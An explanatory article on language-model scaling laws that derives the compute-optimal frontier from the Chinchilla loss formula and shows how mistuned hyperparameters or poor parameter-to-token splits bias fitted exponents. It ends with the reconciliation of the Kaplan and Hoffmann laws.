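# Why scaling-law fits need models trained near the compute-optimal frontier, and what it costs to measure that frontier

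## What is the compute-optimal frontier, and what does a scaling law estimate?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the performance of a machine-learning model to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict the performance of larger models they have not yet trained. Developers of language models use these curves to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on, and forecasters use them to estimate how much a hundredfold increase in spending would improve performance.

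If some of the small models got much less out of their compute than they could have, the fitted curve reflects both how the training method improves with scale and how well each run was set up. The idea of a compute-optimal frontier lets us separate these two effects.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 per cent (e^−2) on the correct token. No model reaches zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. The irreducible loss is the part that remains at any scale, and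 the reducible loss is the rest.

Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a simple approximation ties it to the other two:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of six comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each of the N parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about 6N per token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with an itemised count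 for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the ratio of the two stayed between 0.99 and 1.10. Because the operations per token grow in proportion to N, doubling the model's size at a fixed compute budget halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

A run also has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each update. The batch size is the amount of data used in each update. The learning rate schedule sets how the learning rate rises at the start (the warmup) and decays later.

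Scaling laws are usually power laws, of the form y = k·x^p. Taking logarithms gives log y = log k + p·log x, so a power law plots as a straight line with slope p on logarithmic axes. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as N^−0.076 when data was plentiful, where N is the parameter count. Each doubling of N therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.95, for small and large models alike. Their formulas had no constant term for irreducible loss, although they noted that the trend had to flatten somewhere above zero. Later formulas include this constant, so only the reducible loss plots as a straight line, and the total loss curve flattens as it nears the constant.

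### From the loss surface to the frontier

Size and data both vary from run to run, so a full description needs a formula in two variables. The usual choice is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to more than 400 language models, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they built to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, its inherent unpredictability, though the fit may not measure that exactly. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling studies for particle physicists, points out that the fitted E also depends on the architecture, the inputs and the optimizer (the algorithm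 that updates the parameters), so it can be higher than the lowest loss any predictor could achieve.

The frontier follows from the surface with a little calculus. Fix the compute at C. Then D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows the middle term falls and the last term rises, because a larger model leaves fewer tokens in the budget. The lowest point is where the derivative with respect to N equals zero. After multiplying through by N, that condition reads

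α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

So at the optimum the size penalty and the data penalty stand in the fixed ratio β to α, whatever the budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Now put these back into the two penalty terms. Raising N_opt to the power −α and D_opt to the power −β yields the same power of compute both times, and therefore their sum follows it too:

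L_opt(C) − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The compute-optimal frontier, L_opt(C), is the lowest loss achievable at each compute budget C. It is a power law plus a constant, so one can hope to measure it with small runs and extrapolate it to larger budgets.

With the published values, the optimal model size grows as C^0.45, the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.55, and the reducible loss shrinks as C^−0.154. With ten times the compute, the optimal model is 2.8 times as large and is trained on 3.5 times as many tokens, and the reducible loss falls by about 30 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute.

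*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the surface to 240 of the original data points, reconstructed from a published figure, and got α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37. With these values, the exponent for reducible loss is about 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. The new fit also implies an optimum near 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla model used and that most people now quote as a rule of thumb.

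The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. According to Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, researchers calibrated today's scaling laws for training with plentiful data that the model sees only once.

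### Two ways to miss the frontier

The surface L(N, D) is an idealisation because it leaves out learning rate and batch size. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) explains in a footnote that L(N, D) is ideally the loss of the best architecture of size N under the best possible training on D tokens, but that in practice a study tries one configuration for each pair (N, D) and relies on earlier tuning to have made it a good one.

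*How to scale your HEP ML models* makes the idealisation explicit by writing the frontier as a minimum inside a minimum. For each pair (N, D), find the hyperparameters that give the lowest loss, and call that loss L_tuned(N, D). Then, among all pairs that cost C, find the one with the lowest L_tuned. The excess loss of any run, meaning its height above the frontier at the same compute, accordingly splits into two parts:

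excess loss = [L_run − L_tuned(N, D)] + [L_tuned(N, D) − L_opt(C)]

The left bracket is the extra loss from badly set hyperparameters, and the right bracket is the extra loss from dividing the compute badly between parameters and tokens. Apart from noise, neither can be negative, and both can be positive in the same run.

Gopher, an earlier language model, is the standard example of a bad split between parameters and data. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0. Chinchilla also had a somewhat better optimizer, so the split does not account for the whole gap. The surface gives a rough estimate of how much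 compute Gopher wasted. With the published constants, Gopher's N and D give a loss of about 1.99, while the frontier at the same compute lies at about 1.94. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a well-divided run could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the estimate is about half.

Poorly chosen hyperparameters can also take a run off the frontier, even when N and D are exactly right. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss is clearly worse if the learning-rate schedule is more than about 25 per cent longer than the run, because training ends before the rate has come down far enough. *How to scale your HEP ML models* maps the loss of one small particle-physics model over learning rate and batch size, at training lengths from 40 million to 40 billion tokens. The best combination shifts towards larger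 batches and higher learning rates as the runs get longer, so someone who tunes once and keeps those settings will move away from the frontier as training length increases. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, make the stronger claim that in small models scaling laws emerge only on the fully tuned frontier.

A model's loss partway through a long training run is usually higher than the best loss achievable with that many tokens, because settings that suit 100 billion tokens are usually not the best for 10 billion. In the physicists' account, each run touches the tuned curve only at its end and lies above it everywhere earlier, so tracing the curve takes a separately tuned run for every length.

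### Why the frontier describes a learning procedure

A learning procedure is the full recipe for turning compute into a model. It consists of the architecture, the optimizer, the data, and the rules for setting hyperparameters as scale changes. The definition includes these rules because a recipe with the same learning rate for every model size is of little use at most sizes.

A single loss value at one budget is not enough to judge a training recipe, because an excellent recipe applied carelessly can reach the same loss as a mediocre one applied with great care. The frontier removes this ambiguity because it gives the recipe's loss at each budget when every choice the recipe leaves open is set to its best value. It also makes comparisons between architectures fair. *How to scale your HEP ML models* recommends fixing only the budget and letting each architecture have its own best size, shape,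 amount of data and hyperparameters. Forcing two architectures to share a parameter count or a learning rate would favour whichever one those choices happened to suit.

The frontier still depends on what the training recipe holds fixed. The same guide keeps the optimizer and the shape of the learning-rate schedule constant, and tunes width, depth, batch size and learning rate. Training with a different optimizer would count as a different procedure, with its own frontier. This convention is reasonable, but it means that each frontier applies to a particular way of training language models rather than to language models in general.

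### What people fit, and how

People use the phrase "scaling law" for at least three different curves.

A scaling law can estimate three things. The first is the best loss against compute, L_opt(C), which can be extrapolated to predict how good a larger model will be. The second is the best model size against compute, N_opt(C), from which the best number of tokens follows by division. This is used to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and tokens. The third is the full surface L(N, D), from which one can derive the other two and also predict runs that are off the frontier by design, such as a small model trained far past 20 tokens per parameter. *How to scale your HEP ML models* considers direct fits to the frontier more robust and less compute-intensive, although they cover only the optimal path.

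Two studies can agree on how to divide compute and still disagree widely on how fast the loss falls. The exponent for optimal model size, β/(α+β), depends only on the ratio of α to β. If α and β are both 0.5, or both 0.1, the optimal size grows as the square root of compute. But the reducible loss falls as C^−0.25 in the first case and C^−0.05 in the second, so ten times the compute removes 44 per cent or 11 per cent of it, respectively.

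Hoffmann and colleagues used three procedures to find the optimal split, and most later work follows one of them:

- **Approach 1, training curves at fixed sizes.** Choose a set of model sizes (theirs ran from 70 million to 10 billion parameters) and train each for several different lengths, with a matching learning-rate schedule every time. Plot all the loss curves against compute. At each level of compute, note which run is lowest, and fit a power law to the sizes of the winners.
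- **Approach 2, isoFLOP curves.** Fix a handful of compute budgets; they used nine, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget train models of many sizes, giving each one the C/(6N) tokens it can afford. Loss against the logarithm of model size then forms a valley. Fit a parabola, take its lowest point as the optimal size, and fit a power law through the lowest points.
- **Approach 3, the whole surface.** Collect the final losses of all the runs and fit E, A, B, α and β together, with a method that limits the influence of outliers. The frontier then comes from the algebra above.

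Their exponents for optimal model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported two years earlier. Approach 2 has probably become the most popular of the three. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users, and attribute its appeal to simplicity, since it only requires fitting parabolas and straight lines. Their paper, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, is about the method's biases.

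## Why do models trained off the frontier distort the fitted trend?

A scaling-law fit uses the compute and final loss of each finished run. Each loss is the frontier value, the lowest loss achievable with that compute, plus the run's excess loss, but only the sum is recorded. A final loss of 2.60 nats is consistent with a frontier value of 2.58 or 2.40. The fitted exponent therefore depends partly on how the excess changes between small and large runs.

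Excess loss from training off the frontier distorts the fit more than random noise does. Noise raises the loss about as often as it lowers it, so it largely cancels over many runs, but excess loss is never negative and doesn't cancel. The excess also tends to change smoothly with scale, because the best hyperparameters change with scale, as *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, points out. A power law plus a smooth excess can look like a power law with a different exponent.

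Statistical measures of fit do not detect this distortion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports frontier fits for several model families with R² of at least 0.98 and 95 per cent confidence intervals no wider than ±0.001 on the exponents. Those figures measure how closely the points follow the fitted line, so runs whose distance from the frontier changes smoothly could produce equally good ones.

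Something like this has happened in particle physics. The ATLAS experiment at CERN had estimated that the best model size for identifying jets (sprays of particles from a collision) grows with compute C only as C^0.10, so nearly all extra compute should go into data. *How to scale your HEP ML models* repeated the estimate with larger datasets and with hyperparameters chosen for each scale, and found exponents between 0.49 and 0.55. Both changes probably contributed, so the difference can't be attributed to mistuning alone. According to the same paper, fits to smaller datasets can give biased exponents even when a power law seems to describe the curves well.

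### Excess that shrinks, grows or keeps pace

Suppose a researcher knows the irreducible loss exactly and subtracts it. The true exponent is 0.15, so the reducible loss on the frontier falls from 1.5 at 10^18 FLOPs to 0.752 at 10^20 and 0.377 at 10^22. The researcher trains one model at 10^18 and one at 10^20, and uses the line through the two results to predict the reducible loss at 10^22.

Say that the small run went badly and ended 0.2 too high, at 1.7, while the larger run landed exactly on the frontier. The fitted exponent is

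log₁₀(1.7/0.752) / 2 = 0.177

and the prediction for 10^22 is 0.332, which is 0.044 too low. Reaching 0.332 would really take 2.3 times as much compute. The two lines keep diverging, so at 10^24 the forecast is as optimistic as if the developer had 5.3 times the compute. A mistake on the cheapest run, which made that run look worse, has made the future look better.

Lourie and colleagues found that small models are the most sensitive to their hyperparameters, so careless tuning can easily produce this pattern. Porian and colleagues traced part of the gap between the two best-known scaling laws to warmups that were too long and batches that were too large for the small models.

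Suppose instead that the small run has no excess and the run at 10^20 has the same proportional excess as before, about 13 per cent, and therefore ends at 0.852. The fitted exponent is then 0.123, and the prediction for 10^22 is 0.107 too high, as if the developer had only a fifth of the compute. This error is larger than the earlier one because the last point fixes both the slope and the level from which the extrapolation starts.

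For any two runs, the effect on the slope follows from one formula. Write r for the excess as a fraction of the reducible loss on the frontier, with r₁ and r₂ for the smaller and larger run:

fitted exponent = true exponent − [ln(1 + r₂) − ln(1 + r₁)] / ln(C₂/C₁)

The error in the exponent here depends only on how much the relative excess changes across the runs, and it shrinks as the range of compute widens. The 13 per cent error shifts the exponent by 0.027 when the runs span a factor of 100 in compute, and by half that when they span a factor of 10,000. Over a hundredfold range, the exponent is accurate to within 0.01 only if the relative excess changes by less than about 5 per cent from one end to the other. At 10^20 FLOPs in this example, that is about 0.035 nats.

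Real fits use more than two points, but often not many more. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) fit curves to 14 observations on a measured frontier and to subsets of four. One well-chosen subset gives almost the same curve as all 14, but another gives a visibly wrong one. They conclude that a law meant for long extrapolations needs data close to the lowest achievable loss at every compute scale.

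Excess loss that grows with scale usually comes from hyperparameter rules that worked for small models but stopped working for larger ones. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, compared three newer optimizers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, with the standard AdamW. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step) correctly with model size, all three were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong scaling rules, the advantage vanished quickly as the models grew. Anyone who saw only those runs would conclude that the new optimizers do not scale. Qiu and colleagues suspect that incorrect scaling explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies, one of which found that the speedup fell from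 1.4 to 1.1 by 1.2 billion parameters.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested the simplest such rule, which is to keep the settings fixed, as Bryant and Liu did. The target was a 398-million-parameter model with 16 times the compute of the largest runs in the tuning sweep. Settings extrapolated from fitted power laws gave a clearly lower loss than settings copied unchanged from a 101-million-parameter model.

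It is hard to know in advance whether the excess loss from poorly tuned settings will grow or shrink with model size. Larger models tolerate a wider range of settings, but settings left unchanged as models grow also end up further from the best ones. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) therefore measures robustness, using an exponent for how the loss added by a small learning-rate error changes as the network gets wider.

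A bad rule for splitting compute has the same effect. If a developer follows Kaplan and colleagues and grows model size as C^0.73, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. If the Chinchilla surface is correct, the data penalty B/D^β then falls as C^−0.076, about half as fast as the reducible loss on the frontier. That penalty dominates at large scale, so the measured exponent drifts down towards 0.076. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that moving from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's reduced the compute developers needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. These figures come from comparing two fitted formulas rather than from training pairs of models, so they also reflect differences between the formulas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise derives a reduction that depends on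 the compute budget.

The fitted slope stays correct when the excess is a fixed share of the reducible loss. If every run's reducible loss is 10 per cent above the frontier, the points all move up by the same amount on logarithmic axes and the exponent stays at 0.15. But the fitted curve is too high, and a frontier run could reach the same loss with 1.1^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.9 times less compute. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the exponent, but it invalidates a comparison between two learning procedures if only one has the excess, because the spurious factor of 1.9 is larger than the real optimizer gain of 1.4.

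If the irreducible loss is held at its true value, the excess must be a constant proportion of the reducible loss to leave the exponent unchanged. A constant excess of 0.1 nats on every run becomes a larger share of the reducible loss as that loss shrinks, which would lower the exponent in the example to 0.137. If the researcher also fits the irreducible loss, its estimate rises by the 0.1 nats and the exponent is correct. *How to scale your HEP ML models* describes mistuning as a bias that the fitted exponents and irreducible loss absorb.

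Errors on the horizontal axis follow the same pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) analyzes how miscounting parameters affects the fit. Overstating every model's parameter count by 10 per cent changes only the constant A. But if the recorded size grows as N^s instead of N, the fitted exponent becomes α/s. With s = 0.9, an α of 0.34 becomes 0.38, and the recommended split between parameters and tokens drifts with compute even if it should stay constant.

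### How near is near enough?

No run sits exactly on the frontier, so it helps to know what a miss costs. For the split between parameters and tokens, the Chinchilla surface gives a simple answer. At a fixed budget, take a model m times the optimal size. It can afford only 1/m of the optimal number of tokens, so the size penalty shrinks by a factor of m^−α and the data penalty grows by a factor of m^β. At the optimum the two penalties stand in the ratio β to α. The reducible loss, relative to its optimal value, is therefore

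(β·m^−α + α·m^β) / (α + β)

Raising this ratio to the power (α+β)/(αβ) converts it into compute. With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute required is as follows.

| Model size relative to the optimum | Extra reducible loss | Compute spent, relative to what a well-split run would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 28% | 4.9 times |
| 1/2 | 2.3% | 1.16 times |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.16 times |
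| 3 | 5.7% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 12% | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 25% | 4.3 times |

The valley is very flat near its lowest point. For small misses, the fractional increase in reducible loss is roughly (αβ/2)(ln m)². This has no first-order term, so an error of 10 or 20 per cent in model size barely raises the loss. The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues make the valley somewhat steeper. With them, reducible loss is 3 per cent higher at twice the optimal model size and 37 per cent higher at ten times the optimal size.

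Kaplan and colleagues had done a similar calculation in 2020 with a rather different formula. They found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach a given loss than a model of the optimal size. The Chinchilla constants give 10 per cent more at 0.6 times the optimal size and 17 per cent more at 2.2 times. The two laws give very different optimal sizes, but in both, the compute needed rises slowly as model size moves away from the optimum.

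The fitted exponent is most distorted when the models are compute-optimal at one end of the compute range and the wrong size at the other. Over a hundredfold range of compute, a twofold error in size at that end shifts the exponent by about 0.005, which few studies could detect. A tenfold error shifts it by about 0.05, a third of its value.

A split of compute between parameters and training tokens that is close to optimal at one budget may be far from optimal at a larger one. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 FLOPs each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan's law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. If 2.80 billion was the true optimum, the formula gives the larger model an excess loss of only 1.3 per cent of reducible loss, equivalent to about 9 per cent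 of the compute. But the ratio between the two recommended sizes grows as C^0.23 and reaches about eight by 10^24 FLOPs. At that budget, following the wrong recommendation wastes more than two thirds of the compute.

The formula covers only the split between N and D. It assumes that a model of the wrong size still has the best learning rate and batch size for its N and D, and no equally general formula gives the effect of mistuning them. Even a small difference in loss can matter, however, because language-model loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 per cent difference in total loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in estimated compute.

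### Runs that belong off the frontier

It would be a mistake to conclude that every run should have the best split. Someone who wants the whole surface L(N, D) has to find out separately what more parameters do and what more data does, and runs along the frontier change both at once. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out the consequences. Suppose every run uses the same token-to-parameter ratio k, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the surface collapses to

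L = E + (A + B·k^−α)·N^−α

The data then determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B individually. Many pairs of A and B fit equally well but give very different predictions for any other ratio. When α and β are merely close, as they usually are, A and B can be separated in principle but are poorly determined. The condition number, which measures how much small errors in the data can be amplified in the coefficients, grows as 1/(α − β)².

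The remedy is to train models at a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues had between 0.036 and 341 tokens per parameter. If the best ratio is about 20, the most extreme run used a model more than 20 times the best size for its compute. Kricheli and colleagues also tested designs directly, in a suite of about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. Fits to grids that did not tie tokens to a few fixed ratios predicted held-out losses better than fits to a grid of 12 fixed ratios in 97.3 per cent of comparisons, though the models were all tiny and shared one architecture. When Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published designs, 13 failed their test for well-determined coefficients, but most of those missed by less than a factor of four. They took this to mean that the split was weakly determined, not that the fit was useless.

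Models trained at a single ratio still give a usable law for that ratio, and its slope can match the frontier's even if the ratio is not optimal. The tolerance formula does not depend on the compute budget, so a family of models that is always three times too large has 5.7 per cent extra reducible loss at every budget, and therefore exactly the frontier's exponent.

*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) showed this on real models. It studied over-training, which means using far more tokens per parameter than is optimal. The team trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss for each ratio of tokens to parameters fell with compute along its own straight line, and the lines were nearly parallel. Over-training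 raised the loss at a given compute but left the exponent about the same.

They then fitted a formula with this property to five small models, four trained at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. It predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 per cent, although that run used 300 times the compute of all five together. The error for a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the optimal split was also 0.7 per cent. By the conversion that Qiu and colleagues use, an error of that size corresponds to about 14 per cent in compute. These results are strong evidence that a family of models trained well off the frontier can still be used to estimate the frontier's slope.

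Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 models at 20 tokens per parameter, varying width, depth, attention heads, batch size and warmup. They kept only those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other run had reached a lower loss for the same or less compute, and used the settings from this search for the over-trained runs. They also discarded the models between about 5 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^17 FLOPs because their losses fell below the trend of the others, apparently as a result of batch sizes that gave them more optimization steps. If so, the remaining models were not quite on the frontier. Dropping the better runs kept the excess loss of the remaining models steady, which is sensible for extrapolating a trend, but it leaves the level of that trend slightly too high.

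A fixed token-to-parameter ratio keeps the excess exactly steady only if the best ratio is constant, which requires α and β to be equal. *Skaling* (2026) finds that on Farseer, a grid of about 1,000 models, the best ratio falls roughly as C^−0.14 or C^−0.15. Over a 10,000-fold range of compute, it would change by a factor of nearly four. At a fixed budget, a fourfold error in the ratio is only a twofold error in model size. With the Chinchilla constants, a family of models that started at the best ratio and kept it would end with about 2 per cent extra reducible loss, and its exponent would be off by less than 0.003. A fixed ratio therefore has little effect on the slope over the ranges that researchers usually measure.

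The clearest case of a harmless offset comes from model shape. *How to scale your HEP ML models* finds that the best ratio of width to depth grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. Many earlier studies of jets kept depth constant and increased only width. At constant depth, the parameter count grows as the square of the width, so the ratio also grows as the square root of the parameter count. These models are not the best shape, but they stay about equally far from it, or "uniformly detuned". The paper reports that such a family would have given clean scaling laws, with a higher loss at every budget. The choice was partly lucky, because a family with a constant ratio of width to depth looks just as reasonable on paper but would have moved steadily away from the best shape as the models grew.

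### What each kind of fit requires

Models need to be close to the frontier if the fit will be used to predict the best loss at a larger budget or to compare the compute that two procedures need. Any excess over the frontier biases these results, and a steady relative excess does so without changing the slope, so the slope can't reveal it. If only the exponent is needed, the models can be further from the frontier as long as their relative excess stays steady. The 5 per cent figure above is a rough limit on how much that excess may change over a hundredfold range.

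A fit of the full surface needs some runs that split compute poorly between model size N and training tokens D, but those runs should otherwise be well tuned. The formula takes N and D as inputs, so a model ten times too large for its compute is still informative if it was trained as well as possible for that size and number of tokens. The formula has no input for tuning quality. If poor tuning raised the loss of every run by the same proportion, A and B would rise by the same factor, and the recommended split would not change. But if short runs are tuned worse than long ones, loss appears to fall faster with data than it really does, and the fitted β is too large. In Gadre and colleagues' experiments, the runs at 5 tokens per parameter fell off the trend, which may be partly because their settings came from a search at 20 tokens per parameter.

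IsoFLOP curves also need runs that split compute poorly between model size and data, because locating the minimum requires models on both sides of it. Loss changes little near the minimum, so a small bias in the measured losses can shift its apparent position substantially. Suppose the training settings suit small models better, so that the excess loss they cause is greater at twice the optimal size than at half the optimal size, by 5 per cent of reducible loss. Adding this bias to the quadratic approximation above moves the minimum to a model about a third smaller than the true optimum. If the bias is the same at every compute budget, all the recommended sizes are a third too small but their exponent is right. If the bias fades as models grow, which is plausible when small models are the hardest to tune, the recommended sizes are too small at low budgets and approach the true optimum at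 higher ones, so the fitted exponent for model size is too high.

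## What did the disagreement between the two best-known scaling laws show?

The standard advice on how to divide training compute between model size and data changed sharply between 2020 and 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, which means that model size and tokens should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The two groups trained the same general kind of network on the same task, but no one showed by experiment why they disagreed until 2024. Much of the error came from models trained off the compute-optimal frontier, and most of the rest came from a mistake in counting compute.

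### The two studies and the models that followed

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers). Most runs lasted 250,000 steps with batches of 2^19 (about 524,000) tokens, or 131 billion tokens each. Their learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps and then decayed to zero along a cosine curve. To find the best model for a small compute budget, the team used losses from early in these long runs.

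The raw result was an exponent of 0.88. The team knew that a batch of 524,000 tokens was wasteful for weak models, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small batch:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, and B_crit is the critical batch size, above which larger batches bring diminishing returns. B_crit rises as the loss falls. With the paper's fitted constants, it is about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5 nats and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. The correction cuts the compute of a run that ended at 5 nats to 15 per cent of its recorded value, and that of a run that ended at 3 to 67 per cent. Because the runs with the highest loss shift furthest to the left, the line of model size against compute becomes less steep, and the exponent fell to 0.73. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

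Developers followed the direction of Kaplan's law more than its numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Jurassic-1 had 178 billion, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model should have been trained on 3.7 trillion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a form of Kaplan's law that calls for about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens at GPT-3's compute budget, so GPT-3 was smaller and trained on more data than the law recommended. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the optimum.

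### Removing the faults one at a time

Porian and colleagues reproduced the first law, then corrected its method in stages until they obtained the second. They analysed over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and 12 compute budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs.

| Setup | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Range of best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
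|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Side branch: learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Warmup shortened; learning rate, batch size and β₂ set for each model size; no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The final layer of a language model, its head, gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the network's width times the vocabulary size, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. The head's share therefore falls from most of a small model to very little of a large one. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from the parameter count because models of different depths then fell on a single trend, and they also excluded the head's compute.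 This omits 94 per cent of the compute for the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained and 8 per cent for the largest.

The effect on the exponent can be estimated from the smallest and largest of these models. The true size grows by a factor of 174 between them, but leaving out the head makes it appear to grow by a factor of about 2,500. This stretches the ranges of both recorded size and recorded compute by a factor of 14. If the true exponent is 0.5, compute really grows by 174², or about 30,000, but appears to grow by about 435,000. The apparent exponent is then ln 2,500 / ln 435,000 ≈ 0.60. The omission also understates the compute that small models use, so they appear optimal at compute budgets where a larger model is better, which raises the apparent exponent further.

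Kaplan's 3,000 warmup steps take 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At the smallest budget in the table, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have about 10 million parameters and train for about 200 million tokens, so its run would end with the learning rate at 13 per cent of its intended peak. At the largest budget, the run would last about 9.2 billion tokens, and warmup would take up only 17 per cent of it.

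A small model can get past the fixed warmup only by training for longer, so at low compute budgets the lowest losses came from models that were too small and trained on too many tokens. Once budgets were large enough to get past the warmup, the best number of tokens grew slowly, and nearly all extra compute seemed best used on larger models. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one token of warmup per parameter, which is 5 per cent of a run at 20 tokens per parameter. The exact length matters little. For a 108-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion tokens, warmups between a quarter and eight times this length changed the loss by less than 0.02 nats. A warmup 16 times as long, slightly longer than Kaplan's, added about 0.05 nats.

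In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to learning-rate decay. They argued that losses measured early in a 130-billion-token schedule, before the learning rate has decayed, make short training look less effective than it is, and that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They showed that a decay schedule that doesn't match the training length raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens.

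When Porian and colleagues gave every run its own decay, the exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571. In their reproduction the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point Kaplan's cosine schedule has reduced the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent. All the runs were in effect training at a constant rate, so the lack of decay did not put the small ones at a particular disadvantage. The 2022 explanation was partly right if the learning-rate schedule is taken to include warmup, but the experiment that Hoffmann and colleagues cited for it varied only the decay.

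The earlier runs all used batches of 524,000 tokens, so the 200-million-token run got fewer than 400 updates, while the 9.2-billion-token run got more than 17,000. Having few updates seriously handicaps a model that has barely started to learn. After tuning, Porian and colleagues used batches of about 41,000 tokens for the 5-million-parameter model and 1.3 million for the largest. The fixed batch had been 13 times too large for the smallest model and 2.5 times too small for the largest. The best learning rate fell from 0.013 for the smallest model to 0.0024 for the largest, whereas the earlier runs had used 0.003 for every model.

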